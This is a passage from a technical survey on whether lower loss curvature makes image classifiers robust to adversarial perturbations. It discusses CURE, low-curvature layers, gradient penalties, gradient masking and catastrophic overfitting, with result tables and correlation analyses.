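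Li and Spratling chose the best checkpoints by their robust accuracy on test images, which slightly inflates the peaks. A separate validation set would avoid this, but the bias is unlikely to account for a fall of 6 points. Their curvature measure also misses the kinks in ReLU networks, though it rose and fell with two alternative measures during adversarial training. On these results, robust overfitting is often milder when curvature is lower, but average curvature at the end of training is a poor measure of how much robustness a network has lost on test images.

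## Whether lower average curvature goes with higher robustness

Adversarially trained networks have lower average curvature than ordinary ones, but their loss is also less steep, and either difference could make them robust. To test whether curvature itself matters, researchers have trained networks to have low curvature and then attacked them. Others have measured curvature in a range of networks and calculated how closely it correlates with accuracy.

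### The CURE penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether the drop in curvature they had seen after adversarial fine-tuning caused the extra robustness or was only a by-product. They therefore tried to lower the curvature without using any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularization), minimises

$$\ell(x)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|}.$$

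The unit vector *z* points in the direction of an FGSM step. The penalty, weighted by a constant γ, is the squared length of the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient a distance *h* away along *z*. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. If the loss is quadratic, the penalty is $h^2\|Hz\|^2$, so halving the Hessian *H* reduces it to a quarter.

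They fine-tuned ordinary trained networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the training data, raising *h* gradually over the first five. The penalty needs two backward passes per image, while a strong attack in adversarial training needs around ten. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
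| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE gave the ResNet-18 about five sixths of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives. The comparison is approximate because the figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, not from networks trained alongside the CURE ones. On SVHN, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 12/255 was 0.9% for ordinary training, 28.4% for CURE and 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes either from features of the loss that a quadratic approximation misses or from a poor choice of γ and *h*.

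Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples doesn't protect a network from PGD. CURE uses the same direction as FGSM but penalises the change in the gradient instead of the loss at the end of the step, and this does protect against PGD. During fine-tuning with CURE, the estimated Frobenius norm of the Hessian fell while accuracy under PGD rose, and the final curvature profile closely resembled that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the fall in curvature causes the robustness.

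The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because CURE can also shrink the gradient. Shrinking two gradients is an easy way to reduce the difference between them. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a CURE network on CIFAR-100, its average gradient was less than half as long as an ordinary network's, and just as short as that of a network trained with a penalty on gradient length alone. CURE's results are therefore good evidence that a network can become robust without training on adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that low curvature is the reason.

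### Stronger attacks on CURE networks

A defence that makes gradients smaller or less variable could also make PGD miss harmful perturbations. To check for this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the WideResNet with more PGD steps. Its accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1% with 40 steps, and stayed there with 100. They also attacked it with SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values alone, and its accuracy was 44.5%. If the network's gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have succeeded on many images where PGD failed. When the two attacks were compared on 1,000 images, SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation for only a few.

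These checks date from before AutoAttack. Srinivas and colleagues later tested their CIFAR-100 version of CURE with two of AutoAttack's component attacks. Its accuracy was 50.1% under targeted AutoPGD, which aims for particular wrong classes, and 63.5% under Square Attack. An adversarially trained network had 55.2% and 66.9%, and an ordinary one 22.1% and 52.9%. CURE was therefore still more accurate than ordinary training under these attacks, at least for small perturbations. Srinivas and colleagues don't state the budget for the two attacks, but the AutoPGD accuracies are within two percentage points of those under PGD at a Euclidean budget of 0.15.

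Curvature penalties seem to improve robustness less when training already uses strong adversarial examples. In Li and Spratling's experiments, adding CURE's penalty to adversarial training reduced robust overfitting but didn't raise the best robust accuracy.

### How low-curvature networks work

CURE controls curvature only near the training images. Srinivas and colleagues instead limit it at every possible input by controlling the layers. Their starting point is the chain rule. If a function is a chain of one-dimensional layers $f=f_L\circ\dots\circ f_1$, its normalised curvature satisfies

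$$\left|\frac{f''}{f'}\right|\le\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right|\prod_{j<i}|f_j'|.$$

Each layer contributes its own normalised curvature to the bound, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. The printed formula also multiplies by the layer's own slope. That can't be right, because for a single layer with a slope below 1, the bound would be lower than the actual curvature. For layers with many inputs and outputs, the bound has a similar form with an extra factor for each layer's width.

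Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 3 and the second is a softplus with β = 10. The first layer has no curvature, and a softplus's normalised curvature never exceeds β, so the limit for the whole function is 3 × 10 = 30. Lowering β to 1 reduces the limit to 3, while lowering the first layer's slope to 1 reduces it to 10. Controlling curvature through the layers therefore means controlling both the curvature of the activations and the slopes of the linear layers.

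The ordinary softplus is a poor choice for low values of β. At an input of zero it equals (log 2)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks, and a stack of *n* softplus functions gives $\log(n+1)/\beta$. Srinivas and colleagues subtract the offset to get a centred softplus:

$$s_0(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta u}}{2}.$$

This function is zero at *u* = 0 for any β. It approaches the straight line *u*/2 as β falls to zero and approaches the ReLU as β grows, so a network can learn how much curvature each layer needs.

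To control the slopes, they divide the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by their spectral norm, so that the layer can't lengthen any change in its input. They tried to do the same with batch normalisation, but the networks then diverged or failed to train. They therefore gave each batch normalisation layer an upper limit $\gamma_j$ on its slope and let the network learn that limit. The training loss includes the penalty

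$$\lambda_\beta\sum_i\beta_i+\lambda_\gamma\sum_j\log\gamma_j.$$

Computing it requires neither a Hessian nor images. It is used instead of the bound, which multiplies the slopes and would grow exponentially with the number of batch normalisation layers.

Not all three parts were needed to lower curvature. With all three, the average normalised curvature on CIFAR-100 was 69. With only the learned limits on batch normalisation it was 66, and with only the centred softplus it was 57. Dividing the convolutional weights by their spectral norm did not lower curvature on its own (359, compared with 271 for the ordinary network), presumably because the batch normalisation layers restored the slopes that the division had removed. This division also requires the most computation of the three parts. A pass through the training data took about 160 seconds for the full low-curvature network, 100 for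 an ordinary one, and 500 for either CURE or adversarial training.

### Seven networks on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks from seven training methods, averaging two runs of each. One method combined ordinary softplus activations with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The table lists the networks in order of accuracy under PGD at a Euclidean budget of 0.1. All the networks had clean accuracies between 76% and 78%.

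| Training | Gradient length | Spectral norm of Hessian | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
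| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature layers cut the normalised curvature by about three quarters, from 271 to 70, but raised accuracy at a budget of 0.1 by only 2.2 points. Softplus with weight decay reached the same curvature and gained half a point. The gradient penalty left the curvature higher, at 89, but gained 23.5 points. Most of its advantage must therefore come from something other than low curvature, probably its much smaller slope.

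Low curvature was more useful when combined with a small slope. Adding the low-curvature layers to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This roughly matches the quadratic approximation, in which the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance. Without the gradient penalty, the gain from the low-curvature layers stayed between 1.2 and 2.2 points and did not rise steadily with the budget.

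All four budgets are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a Euclidean change of 0.2 evenly over a CIFAR-100 image changes each value by less than 1/255. Curvature could matter more at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets an attack change the image much more, but these results don't cover that budget.

A rank correlation gives a rough summary of the whole table. Number the networks from 1 to 7 by accuracy at a budget of 0.1, then again from the highest curvature to the lowest, and let *d* be the difference between a network's two ranks. The correlation is

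$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For normalised curvature, the squared differences add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/336, or 0.64. The next table gives the rank correlation for all three measures, along with the ordinary linear correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks. Positive numbers mean that lower values of the measure go with higher accuracy.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
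|---|---|---|
| Normalised curvature | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Spectral norm of Hessian | 0.89 | 0.60 |

(Two networks have the same gradient length. The simple formula gives 0.78 for that measure, and the version that allows for ties gives 0.77.)

The Hessian norm has the highest rank correlation and the gradient length has the highest linear correlation, so seven networks are too few to show which is more closely related to robustness. A rank correlation from seven independent observations has to be at least about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and the one for normalised curvature is well below that. Its correlation also depends heavily on the ordinary network, dropping from 0.64 to 0.43 when that network is left out.

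The networks form two separate groups, so the linear correlation of 0.97 is not much more informative than a comparison between them. Three networks have gradient lengths of 18 or more and accuracies below 40%, while the other four have gradient lengths below 10 and accuracies above 60%.

Srinivas and colleagues also measured VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks on SVHN and VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-100. In all three settings, low-curvature layers with a gradient penalty gave the lowest normalised curvature, and adversarial training gave the smallest gradients. They don't report accuracy under attack for these networks, so the measurements can't be included in the correlations.

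### Correlation and intervention

A strong correlation between average curvature and robustness across hundreds of networks would help predict which new networks were robust, if they came from the same mix of training methods. It wouldn't show whether lowering a network's curvature would make it more robust, because most training methods change slope, curvature and accuracy together. A correlation across training methods can also disappear within each method. For example, adversarially trained networks could have lower curvature and higher robustness than normally trained ones, even if curvature had no relation to robustness within either group.

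Changing how a network is trained gives more direct evidence, but it measures the effect of the change in training. We can attribute that effect to curvature only if the slope and the loss margin stayed about the same. CURE doesn't meet this condition. The low-curvature layers come closer, since the average slope rose by only 12% and clean accuracy hardly changed. The rise in slope probably hid some of the benefit of lower curvature, so the gain of 2.2 points may understate it. Even so, the benefit would have to be ten times the measured gain to match the gain from the gradient penalty.

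Results for combined methods are similar under the stronger attacks. The source doesn't describe the sample, but all the accuracies under attack are multiples of about 0.1 percentage points, which suggests roughly 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Targeted AutoPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-curvature layers | 76.6% | 23.7% | 52.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.4% | 50.3% | 64.7% |
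| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 76.6% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| CURE and gradient penalty | 74.2% | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Low-curvature layers, gradient penalty and adversarial training | 75.4% | 59.2% | 66.9% |

CURE with a gradient penalty did better under AutoPGD than adversarial training alone, which had 55.2% accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Two penalties on unperturbed images can therefore match or exceed adversarial training at these budgets, which supports the theory that slope and curvature both matter. The result doesn't separate their effects, because adding the gradient penalty to CURE also increases the total penalty on the slope.

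### Penalising the slope on ImageNet

If slope has the larger effect, a gradient penalty should also work on larger images and at larger budgets. Earlier attempts had given weak or inconclusive results on ImageNet. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* revisited the idea with the transformer Swin-B and the loss

$$\lambda_{\text{CE}}\,\ell(x)+\lambda_{\text{GN}}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1.$$

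Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of standardised pixel values. If the loss were linear around an image, $(\varepsilon/\sigma)\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$ would be exactly the most that an ℓ∞ attack could raise it. With both weights equal to 1, the formula would then equal the loss in adversarial training. The experiment used weights of 0.8 and 1.2, so the slope had more influence than it would in adversarial training with a linear loss.

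Both robust networks in the table started from the same kind of pretrained network. The adversarially trained one learned from examples made with three steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
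| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and took 63% of the computing time per batch. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 lifted robust accuracy to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gap between the two methods grew with the perturbation budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, it stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. Adversarial training with a smaller budget might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255, which would make the gaps there slightly larger.

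The two networks had almost the same mean gradient length and normalised curvature, so the averages don't support the idea that the gap widens with distance because the gradient penalty left more curvature. Only the local linearity error, which samples the loss at a distance from the image, differed clearly between them, and its mean was 2.3 times as large with the gradient penalty. Two networks can therefore differ by 4.5 points in robust accuracy without a detectable difference in average curvature at the images.

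The same work also tried to change the direction of the gradient without directly limiting its length. The gradient tends to be large along the edges of objects in robust networks and in smooth areas in ordinary ones. Across 10,000 validation images, the average correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength was −0.44 for an ordinary network and 0.57 for both robust ones. Training a network to align the gradients of its class scores with image edges raised its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from zero to 35.0%. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* takes this as evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. But as with CURE, the training could also have changed slope and curvature.

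### Smooth activations

The gradient penalty's success depended on the network's activation function. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, ResNet-50 networks trained with the penalty reached a robust accuracy of about 30% with GeLU or SiLU but only 6.8% with ReLU, despite the same fine-tuning beforehand. The ReLU network's clean accuracy had also fallen to 16.9%, compared with about 60% for the other two, so the training itself had failed rather than produced an accurate network that lacked robustness. This may be why earlier work found gradient penalties disappointing. Smooth activations weren't sufficient, since performance also collapsed with them when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes.

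In adversarial training, by contrast, smooth activations raised robust accuracy by only one or two points. Singla and colleagues tested how much the curvature of a smooth activation matters there by adversarially training ResNet-18 networks at 8/255, each with a different activation, and attacking them with 20-step PGD and five restarts. Activations with higher curvature gave the input Hessian larger top eigenvalues, so the choice of activation changed the loss surface.

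The table orders the activations by their second derivative at zero. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images.

| Activation | Second derivative at zero | CIFAR-10, final training | CIFAR-10, final test | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-100, final test | CIFAR-100, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.00 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 18.6% | 22.5% |
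| GeLU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

Lower curvature greatly reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU. But nearly all of the reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Final test accuracy varied by only about two points, and the best checkpoints became slightly less robust as curvature fell. ReLU, which has a sharp kink, had the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, at 51.1%.

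The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence that lower curvature goes with higher robustness. Final robust accuracy was almost six points higher with SiLU than with LiSHT, and LiSHT was also clearly worst at the best checkpoint. But the other three activations differed by only half a point at their best checkpoints. In adversarial training, a low-curvature activation is therefore most useful without early stopping.

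### Replacing the adversarial loss with an upper bound

Fast adversarial training saves time by using single-step attacks, which can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* keeps the fast attack but replaces the loss on the perturbed image with an upper bound on that loss. Let *z* be the logits for the original image, *z′* the logits for the perturbed image, *p* the original probabilities, and *y* a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The limit of ½ on the Hessian with respect to the logits gives

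$$\ell(z')\le\ell(z)+(z'-z)^\top(p-y)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|^2.$$

For example, suppose the first class is the true one and a perturbation changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0. The three terms are 0.41, 0.58 and 0.50, so the bound is 1.49, while the actual loss on the perturbed image is 1.41.

Minimising the bound lowers the loss on the original image and discourages both logit changes that favour wrong classes and large logit changes in general. The middle term is approximately the slope of the loss along the perturbation times the perturbation's length. Calculating it from logits takes less compute than calculating the input gradient, because the forward pass already gives the vector *p* − *y*.

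The paper reports the effect of applying the bound to nine existing training methods for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When the bound was used throughout training, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose by 1.4 to 4.3 points for six methods and changed by at most 0.1 points for two. For the ninth, FGSM-RS, which starts its single-step attack from a random point, robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. The paper's explanation is that FGSM-RS often produces poor adversarial examples, so the new loss smooths the surface in unhelpful places.

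The bound also raised the robustness of ordinary adversarial training with ten-step PGD from 48.3% to 49.9%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. A second version starts with the bound and gradually returns to the usual adversarial loss. It preserved more clean accuracy for most methods but usually improved robustness less.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* attributes the robustness gains to a smoother loss landscape, because the average top eigenvalue over 1,000 test images was generally lower after training with the bound. Another explanation fits the results equally well, which is that penalising changes in the logits limits their slope, and this can reduce both the attack's effect and the measured curvature. Comparing networks with the same average slope but different eigenvalues could distinguish the two explanations.

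ELLE-A, one of the nine methods, penalises curvature more directly, using the randomly sampled linearity error that Rocamora and colleagues developed. With the usual adversarial loss, it reached 43.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before a single-step attack and has no curvature penalty, reached 45.2%. A direct penalty on curvature is therefore not necessarily the most effective way to make fast training robust.

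### Graph curvature and accuracy on shifted images

Some larger comparisons use the word "curvature" for a property of a network's internal representations. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) looked for a way to predict which checkpoint of a network will do best when the images change, without using labelled examples of the new images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested its checkpoints on newly collected images and on images with corruptions such as noise.

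For each checkpoint and class, they build a graph in which each point is the network's internal representation of one image. They connect two points if each is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. The Ollivier–Ricci curvature of a connection between *u* and *v* is

$$\kappa(u,v)=1-\frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}.$$

The distribution $\mu_u$ spreads a total weight of 1 over the neighbours of *u*, with more weight on closer ones. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the weight must travel to turn $\mu_u$ into $\mu_v$, and *d* is the distance between *u* and *v* in the graph. The curvature is 1 if *u* and *v* have identical neighbourhoods, because no weight has to move. It is 0 if $W_1$ equals *d*, and negative if $W_1$ is greater than *d*.

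High curvature, which here means that neighbourhoods overlap, went with higher accuracy on shifted images (rank correlation 0.68). On corrupted images, the relationship grew stronger with the severity of the corruption. It collapsed or reversed when Hazratian and Zia shuffled the labels or features or rewired the graph, which suggests that it depends on how the representations are arranged rather than on a trivial property such as the number of connections.

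Several other measures, some of them much simpler, had stronger correlations. The correlation was −0.91 for the average length of the representations and 0.93 for anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the representations spread over different directions. The printed p-values are hard to reconcile with each other. By the usual approximation, the p-value for graph curvature is consistent with a sample of about 20 checkpoints, but the p-value for the study's other main measure, a summary of the graph's overall connectivity, is consistent with about 45.

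The checkpoints come from successive stages of training, so they aren't independent networks. Accuracy usually rises during training while many properties of the representations change, and any that change steadily will correlate with accuracy. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out this source of correlation. Hazratian and Zia intend their combined score for ranking checkpoints within a run, not for predicting the accuracy of unrelated models.

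Graph curvature depends on how a network arranges many images relative to one another, not on the loss or its derivatives. The study also doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because the corruptions in its test images weren't chosen to fool the network. High graph curvature goes with good performance, whereas high loss curvature is supposed to go with poor robustness.

### How straight a video looks to a network

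*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the path of a network's representation bends over the frames of a video. If $v_t$ is the change in the representation between two successive frames, the curvature at that moment is the angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$, and the paper averages this angle over the video. Earlier experiments had found that human perception "straightens" natural videos, meaning that the path bends less in perception than in the raw pixel values.

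Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones, and most had straighter paths than the pixels did. Training with larger ℓ∞ perturbations straightened the paths further. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ₂ budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, those that straightened the paths more were also more accurate under attack by a form of AutoPGD. Four networks can show only a rough trend, and the training budget could explain both the straighter paths and the higher accuracy.

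The relationship didn't extend to other kinds of robustness. Networks designed to cope with image corruptions or small shifts didn't straighten natural videos the way adversarially trained networks did. Most of the vision transformers didn't either, though Harrington and colleagues cite work that found them more robust to attack than ordinary convolutional networks. Straighter paths did go with more stable predictions when two ResNet-50 networks were compared on videos unlike their training images. The adversarially trained one had straighter paths, and the probability it gave the correct label varied less from frame to frame.

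The angle between two steps doesn't depend on their length. If a network's representation changed a hundred times as much in response to every small change in the image, the path would be just as straight, although the network could be far easier to fool. A linear layer can also straighten a path. Suppose one step is (1, 0) and the next is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45°. A layer that keeps only the first coordinate turns both steps into 1, and the angle becomes zero. That layer's second derivatives are zero everywhere, so the straightening has nothing to do with the curvature in the input Hessian.

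## Low curvature without robustness

The low-curvature networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained were still easy to attack because their loss remained steep. A network can also be easy to attack when both the slope and the curvature at its test images are almost zero. This can happen because very confident predictions flatten the loss without moving the decision boundary, and because some training methods curve the loss at distances from the image that a single measurement can miss.

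### How confidence flattens the loss

Suppose we multiply all of a trained network's logits by a positive constant *s*, which leaves the predictions and the decision boundary unchanged. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\ell_s(x)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-s(z_y-z_k)}\Big).$$

At a correctly classified image, every difference $z_y-z_k$ is positive. If *m* is the smallest of them, the wrong classes have a total probability of at most $(K-1)e^{-sm}$. The input gradient is at most a constant times $s\,e^{-sm}$, and for *s* above 1 the input Hessian is at most a constant times $s^2e^{-sm}$. Both approach zero as *s* grows, because the exponential shrinks faster than the powers of *s* increase.

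The table shows this for a two-class model with a linear score and a weight vector of length 1, at an image at distance 1 from the decision boundary. The true robustness radius is 1 in every row, and the last column gives the formula's lower bound on it.

| Scale *s* | Loss | Slope | Curvature | Normalised curvature | Radius from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.0050 | 0.000025 | 0.0050 | 1.00 |
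| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 100 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

The formula fails at large scales because the quadratic approximation holds only very close to the image. The normalised curvature rises while the curvature falls, so comparing the two can reveal the problem, as long as the computer can still represent the gradient. Single precision can't store numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵. At *s* = 105, the wrong class's probability would round to zero, and so would the gradient.

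Scaling the logits down also lowers the curvature, because the probabilities become nearly equal everywhere. Yu and colleagues tested this with ε-sharpness, a measure based on the largest rise in loss within a small region. A small CIFAR-10 network had an ε-sharpness of 22.7 after ordinary training and 0.43 after adversarial training. Dividing the ordinary network's logits by 100 reduced its sharpness to 0.095, so it appeared flatter than the robust network.

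### When attacks lose the gradient

PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a short gradient should work as well as a long one. In a two-class network with exact arithmetic, PGD would take the same steps at every *s*. PGD fails when the entries are too small to store and round to zero, because their sign is then zero and the attack stays where it started. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) likewise attributes this form of gradient masking to limited numerical precision.

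*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, describes a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. According to the paper, the Carlini-Wagner loss also depends on the scale of the logits, because it uses differences between them, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. AutoAttack therefore includes a loss that divides one logit difference by another, which cancels the scale.

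Walter and colleagues produced the same failure deliberately. They multiplied the last-layer weights of an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by factors from 1 to 100 and attacked it with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, equal to the clean accuracy, yet the scaled networks still misclassified every adversarial example found at the original scale. They conclude that flatness stopped the attack. But this attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so flatness alone wouldn't stop it, and rounding is more likely the direct cause.

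Defensive distillation has a similar effect. It divides the logits by a constant during training and removes this division afterwards, which leaves the trained network with very large logits. Yu and colleagues tested it along with gradient inhibition, another defence that relies on vanishing gradients. The table gives the accuracy under three attacks.

| Dataset | Defence | FGSM | 30-step PGD | 30-step Carlini-Wagner |
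|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Distillation | 97.3% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Gradient inhibition | 98.3% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 98.3% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distillation | 72.6% | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient inhibition | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 55.7% | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Both defences look better than adversarial training under PGD. PGD was also hardly stronger than FGSM against them, as one would expect with a nearly linear loss. A small gap between the two attacks can therefore mean either low curvature or masked gradients, and an attack on the logits distinguishes these cases.

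Masking can also be partial. *Exploring Misclassifications* compared 19 networks and found four whose accuracy fell by more than 7 points when stronger attacks replaced PGD on the cross-entropy loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a method that gives some training images more weight than others, and found masking that was hard to detect without scaling the logits. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) identified label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class a probability somewhat below 1, as another cause of masking.

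### More steps and attacks without gradients

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked CURE networks for masking by using more PGD steps and the gradient-free attack SPSA, and compared the logit margins after the two attacks image by image. This can reveal more than comparing the two accuracies, because the attacks may succeed on different images. For example, if each attack leaves 44% of images correctly classified but only 38% survive both, 38% is the better estimate of robust accuracy.

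Adding steps is the weaker half of the check, because even a hundred steps won't change the input if the gradient is zero. Yu and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to reduce an ImageNet network's accuracy to 12.5%, while its reported accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD was 42.6%. The figures come from different papers, so other differences between the attacks may have contributed to the gap.

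Gradient-free attacks can also be misled, because most of them rely on the network's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random factor at every query. The predicted class stays the same, but Square Attack may keep a useless change because a small random factor lowered the score. The defence would also distort curvature measurements, because two gradients scaled by different random factors differ even for a linear score, and dividing their difference by a small step size magnifies the error. An evaluator with access to the network should switch off the randomness.

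*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (2020) uses three tests for gradient masking from earlier work by Athalye, Carlini and others. Attacks with many steps should beat single-step attacks, attacks with access to the gradients should beat those without, and attacks with larger budgets should succeed more often. These tests can miss masking. For example, the distilled CIFAR-10 network passes the first by 0.3 points.

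### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting. Before it happened, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

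The network had learned to lower the loss at the end of the FGSM step, but not along the way. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at an image, 3 halfway along the step, and 0.1 again at the end. Training minimizes the loss only at the end point, where it is low. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Anyone who compares only the losses at the two ends would conclude that the surface is flat.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern after varying the FGSM step length at test time. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy at a step of 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255, which the paper calls epsilon overfitting. The strongest perturbation allowed at 6/255 is at least as harmful as any allowed at 2/255, so this drop is a clear warning that the accuracy at 6/255 overstates robustness.

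Andriushchenko and Flammarion detect the distortion with gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where η is random noise drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same pass through the data as the collapse. The measure ignores gradient length, so multiplying the loss by a constant can't change it.

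Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes a linear approximation more accurate. An earlier explanation was that it makes the perturbations more varied, but they found that variety wasn't necessary. Ten-step PGD training with every perturbation forced into a corner of the ℓ∞ budget, as in FGSM, gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Consistent with their explanation, FGSM with early stopping, a fixed step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with early stopping and a random start. The full step of 8/255, also with early stopping, reached 36.4%. Without early stopping, training with a random start still collapsed at 10/255.

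Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter in such a network became an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

To show that local linearity matters for the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign, a penalty on low gradient alignment. With this penalty, FGSM training no longer collapsed on CIFAR-10, even at 16/255, though it took about three times as long. Longer training still slightly lowered robust accuracy on test images, which suggests that robust overfitting is a separate problem.

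### A measure from gradients that training already computes

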